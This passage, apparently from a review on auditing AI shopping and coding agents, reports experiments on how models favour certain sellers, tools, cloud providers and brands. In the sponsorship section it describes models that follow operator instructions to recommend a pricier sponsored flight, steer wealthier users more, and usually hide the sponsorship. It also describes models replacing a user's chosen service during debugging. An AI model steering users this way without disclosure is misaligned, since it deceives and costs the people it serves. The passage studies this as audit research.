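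Even these figures don't show that the site's name causes the choice. Walmart's listings might have clearer titles or more complete snippets than other shops', and the requirement check would miss that.

### Hiding and swapping the site

Two further experiments changed what the agent knew about the site while keeping the offers the same. In the first, Song and colleagues replayed the saved searches of 11 of the models with the web addresses removed and the sites' names masked, then restored the addresses, and finally the names. Restoring both raised the average score of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9 points. For nine of the 11 models, restoring the addresses alone produced more than 80% of the increase in the gap between preferred and avoided sites.

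Hiding the site weakened the preference even though the offers were identical in all three versions, so differences between the offers can't explain all of it. The preference that remained could come from the listings' wording or from clues to the site that the masking missed.

In the second experiment, the researchers took a matched pair of offers, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and masked the names in the text. They showed the agent the pair with the true web addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders each time, and told it to choose exactly one offer. This balanced content and position across the two addresses.

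In shopping, every model was more likely to choose an offer when it carried the preferred label. The gain ranged from 19 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano to 65 with Llama-4-Maverick. The median was about 40 points, equivalent to a 70–30 split in favour of the preferred site. For hotels, the gains were smaller, at 3 to 24 points, and three of the 12 were not statistically significant. One of those three, for Gemini-3.7-Flash, is based on only 15 pairs.

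This is the best evidence that the displayed site changes the agent's choice, but it doesn't show that the agent is wrong to respond to the site. The shopping pairs came from whichever sites each model preferred or avoided, so some swaps probably involved a shop and a social network. The agent can infer that the user can probably buy the product at a walmart.com address and probably can't at a reddit.com address.

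### Missing prices and corrective instructions

Search snippets often omit the price, so an agent can use the website to guess whether an item fits the user's budget. In one example, the user wanted a shirt for under 50 dollars and neither listing showed a price. The model chose the Walmart listing, reasoning that Walmart's prices were usually low enough.

To test whether such guesses cause the preference, Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both offers. In two other tests, they left out the price and added an instruction instead. One instruction was "The tagged source URL has no relation whatsoever to the product's price." The other was that the avoided retailer usually sells cheap products. The table shows how often each of five models then chose the preferred site's offer.

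| Model | No change | Same price shown | Told the site is unrelated to price | Told the avoided site is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

Supplying the price reduced the preference in all five models, but by very different amounts. Guesses about price seem to explain most of the preference in Tulu-3-8B, but they explain very little of it in Qwen3.5-27B, where something else about the site must matter more.

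Telling the models that the site is unrelated to price had almost no effect. Similarly, telling the ACES agents to ignore position left most of the position effect in place. Telling the models that the avoided retailer is cheap worked better, but only by adding an opposite bias. The operator would also have to know in advance which site the model avoids, and make a claim that may be false.

### Is reputation legitimate evidence?

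A sensible shopper also considers who is selling. The product page rarely shows whether the parcel will arrive on time, whether the seller will accept a return or whether the product is counterfeit. A site's reputation is some evidence on all three. On this view, an agent that prefers Walmart is making a reasonable inference when other information is missing, and an agent that ignored the site would serve its user worse.

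In tests by Song and colleagues, the models tended to favour sites that generally return suitable results. Among the 20 sites that each model saw most often in shopping searches, those whose results met more of the users' requirements tended to have higher preference scores, with a correlation of 0.78. For hotels it was 0.60. The shopping figure fell to 0.58 when they included the 30 most common sites. Some of the correlation may only reflect differences between shops and social networks, and meeting the stated requirements doesn't show that a site delivers reliably.

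Seller preferences can also depend on what the user is buying. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 mostly small models pairs of offers that had equivalent content but named different sellers, drawn from 70 e-commerce platforms. Best Buy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics but 51% for groceries, a difference that a general preference for familiar names would not explain.

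But Khan and colleagues also found responses to reputation that are hard to defend. In tests with news outlets, models often weighed an outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave the number of years or the founding date. Some models preferred sources with more followers, while others preferred those with fewer. Recognition of a source can also depend on how its name is written. GPT-4.1-nano preferred the Associated Press fact-checking service 80% of the time under its usual name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. The researchers warn that impostors could exploit names that look like a trusted source's.

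Some of the gaps between sellers are also hard to explain by reputation. Booking.com and Expedia are both large, established companies, and none of the evidence here shows that one treats guests better than the other. Amazon, Walmart and eBay all host outside merchants, so a website's reputation may be a poor guide to the merchant who ships the stapler. A good returns policy also doesn't help a user whose agent has selected a product without the feature they asked for, which the inversion test shows can happen.

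Determining whether the agents' preference for Walmart is justified would require records of late deliveries, refused returns and fraud for each site. An auditor could add this information to the listings, as Song and colleagues did with price, and measure how much of the preference disappears. Until then, the preference is unexplained, but there is no good reason to call it unjustified.

### Tools from little-known vendors

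Reputation is less likely to matter where vendors are little known. Agents often use external tools, such as a weather service or a translator, through an interface called an API. The companies that offer these tools usually charge per request, so they can earn money each time an agent selects them.

For *BiasBusters* (2025), Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues collected ten groups of five interchangeable tools from an online marketplace. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool appeared first once. They tested seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded.

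The measure of bias is the total variation distance from an equal split. With five tools, this is half the sum of the differences between each tool's share and 20%, ignoring minus signs. It equals the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If one tool gets 57% and the other four get 10.75% each, the distance is 0.37. If one tool gets everything, it is 0.8.

The models' average distances ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same measure for positions in the list varied more, from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore had the weakest preference among tools and the strongest among positions. This fits the broader results, in which models relied more on position when no tool clearly dominated.

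Five of the seven models tended to favour the same tools. The best single predictor of a tool's share of selections was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but seven features of the tools together explained less than 40% of the variation in shares. Replacing descriptions with random text shifted choices more, and more consistently, than replacing names. In the shopping results, by contrast, the web address had a large effect. A likely reason is that the models have a lot of information about Walmart and almost none about the vendor of a small weather tool, so they rely on the vendor's own description.

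Training a model on a tool's documentation can make it favor that tool more. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) full of one tool's documentation. The tool's share in its group rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still short of an equal share. Most of the increase came in the first third of the training.

Researchers also tested a remedy in which a second model lists the tools that can do the job and software picks one at random. The second model almost never included an unsuitable tool, though it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. Choosing at random spreads the business much more evenly, but it makes sense only if the tools are interchangeable. A shopper would not want an agent to choose at random between an honest seller and a fraudulent one whose listing meets all the requirements.

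### Cloud providers in generated code

When a model writes a program that needs outside services, it often chooses the supplier. The user may not notice, and switching later can be expensive. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), an early audit, tested seven models from 2024 and earlier with 17,014 prompts across 30 uses such as speech recognition and cloud hosting.

The study measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when all providers get equal use and approaches 1 when one provider gets nearly all of it. The median was 0.80, the same value as if one of five providers got all the use. However, a provider that any model used even once is included in the calculation for every model, which raises the scores of models that never used it. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", so the figures may not apply to a company looking for a commercial supplier.

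When the models wrote code for cloud hosting, more than 30% of their programs used Amazon and only 2% used Microsoft Azure. An industry report put Amazon's market share at 32% and Azure's at 23%, so Azure's low figure is hard to explain by popularity alone. However, market share doesn't determine which service suits a small Python program.

Zhang and colleagues found that models replaced the user's chosen service in 11,582 of 571,057 answers (2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 3.9%. Replacements were most common when users asked the models to debug code or translate it from Python to Java. Some replacements in translated code may have been necessary, because not every Python library has a Java version. Replacements during debugging are harder to justify, particularly if the new service charges a fee.

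*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models favour their own developer's services, which the figures above don't show. The study used 20 programming tasks that several suppliers could fulfil. It compared ten models linked to a supplier, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova Pro, with three unlinked models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. It measures bias as the share of programs in which a linked model uses its supplier's services, minus the share in which the three unlinked models use them. Parikh similarly compares how often different developers' models recommend Claude.

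When choosing a messaging service, Google's models chose Google, but so did all the others except Amazon's models, which chose Amazon. After the subtraction, Amazon's models show an excess preference on this task and Google's do not.

Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias, of up to 18.8 percentage points, towards the company they were linked to when they wrote single pieces of code. The bias reached 39.2 points when the models worked as agents and built a ten-file project. Catal and colleagues count OpenAI's models as linked to Microsoft because the companies are partners, though this link is looser than the one between Google's models and Google's own cloud.

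They also examined whether an agent's first choice of supplier carries over to later files. When the first file used the linked supplier, later files for unrelated jobs also used it up to 90.3% of the time. This doesn't prove that the first choice caused the later ones, since a model that always chose Google would score 100% even if its first choice had no effect. Keeping one supplier for a whole project can also be good practice, because it means one account and one bill. But it disadvantages users who would have chosen a different supplier if the agent had asked them before writing the first file.

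The preference seems to come more from the model than from the software around it. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) cites work by Ong and Vikati on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They found that the libraries Claude Code recommended changed when a release introduced a new model, but not when it changed only the surrounding tool.

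## How answers change with wording, language, interface and operator instructions

In most of the audits described so far, researchers wrote the questions themselves, usually in English, and sent them to a model's API. Shoppers type their own words, in their own language, into a website or app, and the company that runs it may have added web search, hidden instructions or advertising. If an auditor finds that a model recommends Kestrel staplers in 60% of answers, that figure applies to one wording sent through one channel, and shoppers may see Kestrel far more or far less often.

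### The same question asked three times

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people had really asked chatbots. The researchers found 2,528 requests for commercial advice in two public collections of conversations and selected 117 about physical products, leaving out any that were very specific or mentioned a place. Half of the questions had eight words or fewer.

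In September 2026, the researchers submitted each question three times under each of five conditions: the ChatGPT website, OpenAI's API, the Gemini website, Google's API, and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with many search results. On the two chatbot websites, they used Dutch internet connections, a fresh browser and no account. Of 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. In nearly all the others, the researchers could not recover an AI Overview for the search.

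The researchers compared answers using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of products that both answers recommend divided by the number of different products across the two. Suppose one answer recommends one stapler each from Kestrel, Harrow and Merlin, and the next recommends the same Kestrel and Harrow staplers and one from Osprey. Two of the four staplers appear in both answers, so the overlap is 0.5, although two-thirds of the first list also appears in the second. When two lists are equally long and their overlap is *J*, the share of the first list that also appears in the second is 2*J* ÷ (1 + *J*).

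| Measure | ChatGPT website | Gemini website | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product overlap between two repeats | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| Answer states a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Answer calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |

If the lists were equally long, about 30% of ChatGPT's products would reappear in the next repeat, compared with 45% for Gemini and 59% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT's answers overlapped with each other about as much as they did with AI Overviews' answers.

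The product overlaps are lower bounds, because the count treats "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Nobody has measured how much higher the true figures are. This also weakens the comparison between systems, since a system that varies its product names more will look less consistent even if it recommends the same phones.

This problem affects the second row of the table less. ChatGPT usually endorsed something in the first person, with phrases like "my pick would be", while Gemini and AI Overviews rarely did. An audit that counts every mention equally would miss this difference. ChatGPT was also inconsistent on 21% of the questions, where one of its three answers differed from the other two in whether it stated a preference.

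Malthouse and colleagues use two measures to summarize lists that change between repeats. The first is the probability that a brand appears among a given number of recommendations. The second is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the brand's average score over all the answers, where first place scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on, and absence scores 0. Suppose Kestrel comes first in two of ten answers, fourth in four, and is missing from four. Its probability of appearing is 60% and its mean reciprocal rank is 0.3. A brand that came first in three answers and was missing from seven would also have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.3, but its probability of appearing would be 30%, so an auditor needs both figures.

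### Can the API stand in for the website?

An API is much easier to audit than a website because the auditor can choose the model, fix the settings and send thousands of requests. To test how far the API's answers differ from the website's, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after capturing the website's answer. They then compared the web domains of the sources that each answer displayed.

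ChatGPT's website and API shared 12.0% of their domains on average, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. The website and API had no domain in common in 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of the Gemini pairs.

Random variation explains part of the difference between website and API answers, but probably not all of it. Two answers to the same question on ChatGPT's website shared 26.0% of their domains, and two from its API shared 37.9%. For Gemini, the figures were 29.8% and 43.0%. For both services, the overlap within each channel was at least twice the overlap between the website and the API.

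The kinds of source also differed. OpenAI's API displayed manufacturers' sites such as Nvidia's and Asus's more often, while the ChatGPT website displayed more technology publications. Google's API was 44 percentage points more likely than the Gemini website to display YouTube. Different sources probably sometimes lead to different recommendations, but the researchers didn't compare the products recommended, so the size of any difference is unknown.

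The cause is also unclear. The ChatGPT website did not show which model had written an answer. When the researchers asked, ChatGPT named GPT-5.6-Luna, the model they had chosen for the API, but they couldn't verify this. The website might have used another model, different search settings or its own instructions.

Displayed sources are an incomplete record of what an agent retrieved. OpenAI's search tool returned about 37 pages per question through the API, and the final answer cited about three. When Song and colleagues measured preferences between sellers, they had the full list of search results, so they could count the offers that an agent rejected. An auditor who has only the citations can't count those offers.

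The amount of random variation may be more similar between the website and the API. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, asked for software in six categories, six times each. ChatGPT's first choice changed at least once in four of the six categories on the website, through the API with web search, and through the API without it, but the four categories were not always the same. An API audit might therefore give a fair idea of how unstable recommendations are in general, but not of which ones are unstable for users.

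### Rewording the question

Companies that track how often chatbots mention a brand usually repeat a small, fixed set of questions. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026, who work at Unusual, a vendor in this field) tested how much the answers depend on exact wording by rewording about 20 buying questions, each in several ways. Some changes were cosmetic, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (customer relationship management software). Others added a constraint, such as "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people".

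The researchers asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each version 20 times, through APIs with web search turned on. For comparison, they asked 50 other questions 30 times each with identical wording. Both parts of the study took about 6,000 runs.

| Two answers compared | Average overlap of recommended brands |
|---|---|
| Same wording, same model | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| Same wording, models from different developers | 0.33 |
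| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 |
| Added region, language or narrower need | 0.135 |

A 30-person start-up and a multinational need different software and should get different recommendations, so the last figure doesn't show a fault in the models. Cosmetic rewording is the better test, because the buyer wants the same thing in both versions. For lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.288 means that about 45% of the brands appear in both lists, compared with 67% to 76% when the wording stays the same.

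With a 95% interval of 0.215 to 0.361, chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but two features of the design may exaggerate it. The researchers repeated different questions from the ones they reworded, and the repeated questions may have had more settled answers. Some of the "cosmetic" changes also alter how many brands a good answer would contain. For example, a list would suit "Compare top CRM tools", but a single name would suit "which CRM should I use". If one answer has five brands and the other has one, their overlap can't exceed 0.2.

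Jack and colleagues also write that rewording a question changes the answer more than switching to another developer's model does. The interval around 0.288 includes 0.33, so their data doesn't establish this.

Wadi and Ma found that position effects weakened when models reasoned more, but Jack and colleagues found that more reasoning had little effect on sensitivity to wording, changing the overlap between answers to reworded questions by at most 0.05. They compared low and high reasoning effort on reworded questions only with GPT-5.4 mini, so the result may not hold for larger models. They plausibly explain that extra reasoning can help a model find the one right answer to a mathematics problem, but a request for the best CRM has many defensible answers.

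Repeats of the same question overlapped more in this study than on the three consumer services that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested. Much of the difference may come from counting brands rather than products. A shift from an iPhone 17 to an iPhone 17 Pro reduces the product overlap but leaves the brand overlap unchanged. Jack and colleagues also standardised the spelling of names, and counted a brand only if two language models agreed that the answer recommended it.

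The amount of random variation also depends on who the buyer is. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) reports that brand overlap between repeats ranged from 0.27 to 0.65 across ten types of imaginary buyer. It was highest for an American e-commerce operator, because the answers for this buyer kept returning to Shopify and related products. An auditor who measures random variation with one imaginary buyer shouldn't assume it is the same for another.

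A brand's apparent dominance can also disappear when the questions are more varied. Malthouse and colleagues found DeWalt in every answer to a fixed request for a cordless drill. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a pilot in one industry in which 150 answers to a wide range of buyers' questions contained 751 mentions of 530 brands. The ten most common brands accounted for only 9.3% of the mentions.

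The questions in that pilot covered many different needs, so even good advice would produce some of the spread. The researchers had first treated each imaginary buyer's questions as rewordings of a single need. They dropped this interpretation because the brands in answers to two questions from the same buyer overlapped by 0.010, less than the 0.020 between different buyers. An auditor measuring sensitivity to wording should first check that the rewordings ask for the same thing.

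Jack and colleagues conclude that adding more wordings is unlikely to fix brand-mention tracking, because buyers can phrase a request in far more ways than a tracker can test. They suggest looking at clicks and sales instead. An auditor comparing Kestrel with Harrow has an easier task, since they can test both brands with the same set of wordings, but the result may not hold for other wordings. If Kestrel leads by 20 points with one wording and trails by 10 with another, the auditor should report both figures along with the average.

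### Language and location

Changing the language of a question can replace the whole shortlist. On 29 and 30 August 2026, Żatuchin asked the ChatGPT website for accounting software for freelancers, using connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn. The table shows how many of six identical runs included each supplier.

| Connection | Asked in English | Asked in the country's official language |
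|---|---|---|
| Berlin | FreshBooks 6, Wave 6, QuickBooks 5, Lexware 3, sevdesk 3, Accountable 3 | Lexware 6, sevdesk 6, Papierkram 6 |
| Oslo | FreshBooks 6, QuickBooks 6, Wave 6, Fiken 1 | Fiken 6, Tripletex 6, Conta 6 |
| Istanbul | FreshBooks 6, QuickBooks 6, Xero 6 | Paraşüt 6, Logo 6, Mikro 3 |
| Tallinn | FreshBooks 6, QuickBooks 6, Wave 6 | Merit Aktiva 6, SimplBooks 5, Directo 5, Xero 1 |

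Global suppliers appeared in only one of the 24 runs in the official languages. No local supplier appeared in the 12 English runs from Istanbul and Tallinn. Each test had only six runs, but if language made no difference, a split of six to none would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand comparisons.

Żatuchin then tested language separately from location. When he asked in Turkish from Berlin, ChatGPT answered in Turkish but mostly recommended German suppliers. Lexware and sevdesk each appeared in five of the six runs, while the Turkish supplier Paraşüt appeared in one. When he asked in Russian from Tallinn, ChatGPT named an Estonian supplier in four of six runs, global suppliers in all six, and a Russian supplier in none. The connection's location apparently determined which country's suppliers ChatGPT considered, and the language affected whether it recommended local suppliers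 at all.

Two of ChatGPT's six English answers from Tallinn mentioned that the user was in Estonia and that tax and electronic invoicing rules favoured a local system, but then recommended five global products. A lack of information about the user's location therefore doesn't explain the English results.

The effect did not appear for project management software. No local supplier came up in any country or language, even though Germany has several. Żatuchin suggests that the effect depends on national regulation, because accounting software has to follow each country's tax rules and project management software does not. He reached this explanation after seeing the results and had only one category of each kind, so it is no more than a reasonable guess. If he is right, the language of the question should matter little for products without country-specific rules, such as staplers.

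Web search is another possible explanation. A query in Norwegian is likely to find Norwegian pages, which are more likely to discuss Norwegian suppliers. The website runs returned no citations, so Żatuchin could not test this.

Rienecker and colleagues measured the American tilt by asking questions in English from Sweden. These results suggest that a Swede who asks in Swedish may get a different mix of brands, at least for products like accounting software. Language made no visible difference when Chu and Hou asked models, in English and Chinese, to choose from a fixed list of skincare products. Language may therefore affect which brands a model recalls or finds more than how it compares brands it is given, though the two experiments are too different to establish this.

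Auditing in several languages can also introduce new counting errors. Żatuchin's first search of Turkish answers from Berlin found a supplier called Kolay in four of six runs, but every match was the ordinary Turkish word for "easy".

### When the operator has a sponsor

The company that runs an agent can also change the agent's recommendations with a few lines of text. These usually go in the system prompt, which comes before the user's first message and is normally hidden from the user. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a modified ChatGPT system that works personalized advertisements into its answers. The system used only instructions and retrieved text, and it could promote even obscure brands that were absent from the model's training data.

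In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and the University of Washington studied what models do when such an instruction conflicts with the user's interest. They had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged the model to prioritize sponsoring airlines but didn't require it to. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much as the other. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

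Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not systematically raise these rates.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed wealthier from details such as their occupation. The average rate was 64% for well-off users and 49% for disadvantaged users. An auditor who tests only one kind of customer could therefore misjudge how much sponsorship affects recommendations to others.

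In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models the commission, from 1% to 20%, and the user's wealth. They then fitted a model that has this form:

log(odds of recommending the sponsored flight) = α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission in dollars

Here α is the general tendency to recommend sponsored flights, β is the weight given to the cost to the user, and γ is the weight given to the company's income. A model with a high α and a γ near zero tends to recommend sponsored flights regardless of how much the company earns from them. Most models responded to the user's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission. Some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could do little to increase the rate.

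Two rewordings of the instruction with the same meaning produced no statistically significant change in the average rate. Rewording had a large effect in Jack and colleagues' study, but the models there had to find brands themselves, whereas here they chose between two flights. Opposite changes in individual models could also have cancelled out in the average.

Changing the meaning of the instruction had less predictable effects. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every condition, with rates often above 90%. An auditor therefore has to run the model with a system prompt, not just read the prompt, to know what it does.

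The user's message can also override a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that adding about thirty tokens to the user's request removed the effect of sponsorship on all of them. This remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products, such as predatory loans. Most users are unlikely to know they need this addition, so the rates without it probably describe ordinary use better.

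### Separating an instruction from a learned preference

A learned preference is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is present for every company that uses the model. An instruction in a system prompt applies only where an operator has put it, and the operator can change it in minutes. The instruction determines which airline benefits, but the strength of its effect depends on the model. Wu and colleagues gave every model the same kind of instruction, and the rates ranged from 28% to 83% among the five models listed above.

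An auditor who has the system prompt can separate the agent's own brand preference from the effect of the instruction by running the agent without the instruction, with the instruction favouring Kestrel, and with the same instruction favouring Harrow. Suppose that without any instruction the agent chooses Kestrel over a matching Harrow stapler 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). If sponsorship multiplies a brand's odds by four, the results would be as follows.

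| Instruction | Kestrel's share | Harrow's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| Favour Kestrel | 86% | 14% |
| Favour Harrow | 27% | 73% |

The sponsored brand gets 86% in one case and 73% in the other. The average of about 79% reflects the instruction, and the 13-point gap reflects the agent's existing preference for Kestrel. Randomizing the sponsor, as Wu and colleagues did, gives a fair average, but the gap is visible only if the auditor also reports each brand separately.

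The auditor needs everything the agent receives in real use, including search results and tool descriptions, because an operator can also favour a brand by listing it first or leaving out its rivals. A written policy is a poor substitute because, according to *TourMart* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing travel agents that earn commissions, outsiders can't audit operators' internal prompt rules, and the rules can silently stop working when the model changes. The usual commercial test, which compares booking rates between two versions of a service, doesn't help either, because it counts a booking as a success even if the agent steered the traveller to a worse hotel.

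An auditor who can't see the prompt can still compare different services. If several unrelated shops use the same model and all their agents favour Kestrel, the model's weights are a likely source of the preference. If one shop's agents favour Kestrel whichever model they run on, the shop's instructions or product ranking are more likely sources. Neither inference is certain, since unrelated shops may buy their search results from the same supplier, and the auditor may not know which model each shop uses.

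Another way to test whether an instruction causes a preference is to give the model that instruction through the API. Lehr and colleagues did this by telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, which reproduced its self-preference. This showed that an instruction could produce the effect, but not that the ChatGPT website used the same one. If a preference appears on the website but not through the API, the cause may not be an instruction, because the website could be running a different model.

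The cause of a sudden change in recommendations can also be unclear. The operator may have edited the prompt, or the developer may have updated the model. For example, a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed a position effect.

The agent's answers are unlikely to reveal the instruction. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, the user asked to book a particular flight and the model often brought up a sponsored alternative. When it did, it didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and 89% of the time with GPT-5.1. It left out the price 21% of the time on average. These figures cover only what models disclosed unprompted, and a model might disclose more if the user asked directly.

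### Advertising and access to data

OpenAI expanded advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. They cite research in which ads were most likely to accompany requests for product recommendations, appearing in 10% to 14% of sessions. OpenAI describes ads as separate from ChatGPT's product results, but a program that collects whole pages could still count an advertised brand as a recommended one. Auditors therefore need to record ads separately, along with the country, the date and whether the user was logged in. They can then compare answers to the same question with and without an ad to check whether the recommendations change.

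European law may eventually make these systems easier to audit. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets stricter rules for services that the European Commission designates as very large. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional obligations, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Commission also gains powers to investigate how the service and any related systems work. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the designation brings independent audits and gives researchers access to data, and that the systemic risks include risks to online shoppers.

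An auditor of brand preferences would find the system prompts, the model version behind each answer, and the rules for selecting advertisements the most useful records. The Commission's announcement doesn't specifically mention any of these. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. The designation covers ChatGPT, but not every shop that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model and writes its own instructions.

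## How training produces preferences that nobody planted

If an agent still favours Kestrel after the auditor has deleted the operator's instructions, the model probably acquired the preference in training. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each stage of training can teach a model something about brands as a side effect.

### What each stage could teach

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including what reviewers, advertisers and customers have written about brands. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) found in *The Popular Get More Popular* that models ranked the same product page lower under an invented brand than under its real one. The models had no web search, so the real name's advantage must come from what they learned in training. Repetition alone has some effect, since a small model chose one tool more often after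 Blankenstein and colleagues trained it on that tool's documentation.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. *Process-Supervised LLM Recommenders via Flow-guided Tuning* (2025) attributes much of the popularity bias in language models trained as recommenders to this stage, because the usual training objective favours items that occur often in the examples. A general assistant's examples cover many subjects, so they may teach it much less about products.

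In preference optimization, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked better. The usual method, DPO, adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the better answer − gain of the worse answer))

An answer's gain is the rise in its log-probability since the stage began, β is a constant, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*)). The loss falls when the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The formula does not include why an answer is better, so the model can learn from any feature that the better answers tend to share, including a brand or a shop.

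In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as buying a product that meets a request, and receives a numerical reward for the result. If most of the rewarded purchases come from one shop, the model may learn to favour that shop.

### Following a brand through the stages

Most developers release only the finished model, so outsiders can't tell when a preference appeared. Parikh used three models with public copies from every stage of training: OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B. He tested them on the 26 categories in which his panel of 102 models names one brand but picks another, such as naming Nike but picking Brooks.

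A model that has only been pretrained can't answer a request for advice, but it can complete a sentence. The pretrained Tulu model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. In 16 categories, the brand the panel recommends differs from the one it names. Phrasing the sentence as advice raised the recommended brand's share in 7 to 10 of these categories, depending on the model, and lowered it in at most one. The association between certain brands and advice therefore exists before anyone trains the model to be an assistant.

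To compare the stages on the same choice, Parikh gave each version of each model a list of three brands, in two orders, and asked which one it would pick. He started the reply with "I'd pick" and calculated the probability that each brand would come next. The table shows how often the panel's pick (Brooks, for example) beats the brand the panel names (Nike).

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during preference optimization, in points (90% interval) |
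|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

Reinforcement learning, the last stage, barely changed the shares. In a fourth model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the share rose from 58% after pretraining to 79% in the finished version, but its developer released no versions in between.

Some of this rise occurs because Parikh selected categories in which finished models tend to switch brands, so the timing of the rise is more informative than its size. In his analysis of all 42 categories, which avoids this selection, preference optimization tended to help brands that the pretrained model was less likely to name, although the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.23.

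This can be reconciled with Monaco and colleagues' finding that commercial AI search engines favour popular brands. The most popular fifth of their 1,176 brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Brooks and Firefox are less famous than Nike and Chrome, but they are still well known. A model could easily prefer the second or third most famous brand to the first and still leave out hundreds of small ones.

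The timing is less certain than the table suggests. Parikh also had the models pick from lists they had written themselves. In answers sampled from OLMo 3 7B, the share naming the panel's pick barely changed during preference optimization, from 34% to 36%, then rose to 42% during reinforcement learning. For the same lists, the probability the model assigned to that pick had jumped from 37% to 51% during preference optimization. Users receive sampled answers, so for this model most of the change they would see came during reinforcement learning. For the other two models, both measures rose during preference optimization. When asked for a recommendation without a list, OLMo 3.1 32B had already shifted during supervised fine-tuning.

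All three models also come from one developer and share much of their training recipe. Models across the panel show the same switch between brands, but those from other developers may have acquired it at a different stage of training.

### Preference data with almost no brands

The preference data seems to contain too few answers that praise Brooks to explain the preference for it. Parikh searched the 260,000 pairs used for OLMo 3 for requests that mention one of the 26 categories and a word such as "recommend" or "best", and noted the first brand in each answer. The panel's pick came first in three of the better answers and one of the worse ones. The brand the panel names came first in five of each. Tulu's data had similarly few such answers.

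So few examples can hardly explain a shift of 24 points. But the search would miss indirect associations. For example, pairs in which the better answer stresses privacy might raise Signal's chances without mentioning a messaging app.

The shift also appears in choices that don't involve brands. When Parikh asked OLMo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimization. Ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Preference optimization may therefore teach a general idea of what a considered choice looks like, which then affects all the model's choices, including brands. Parikh calls this idea taste. He doesn't know exactly how it forms, but suspects it comes from the models that judge the answers.

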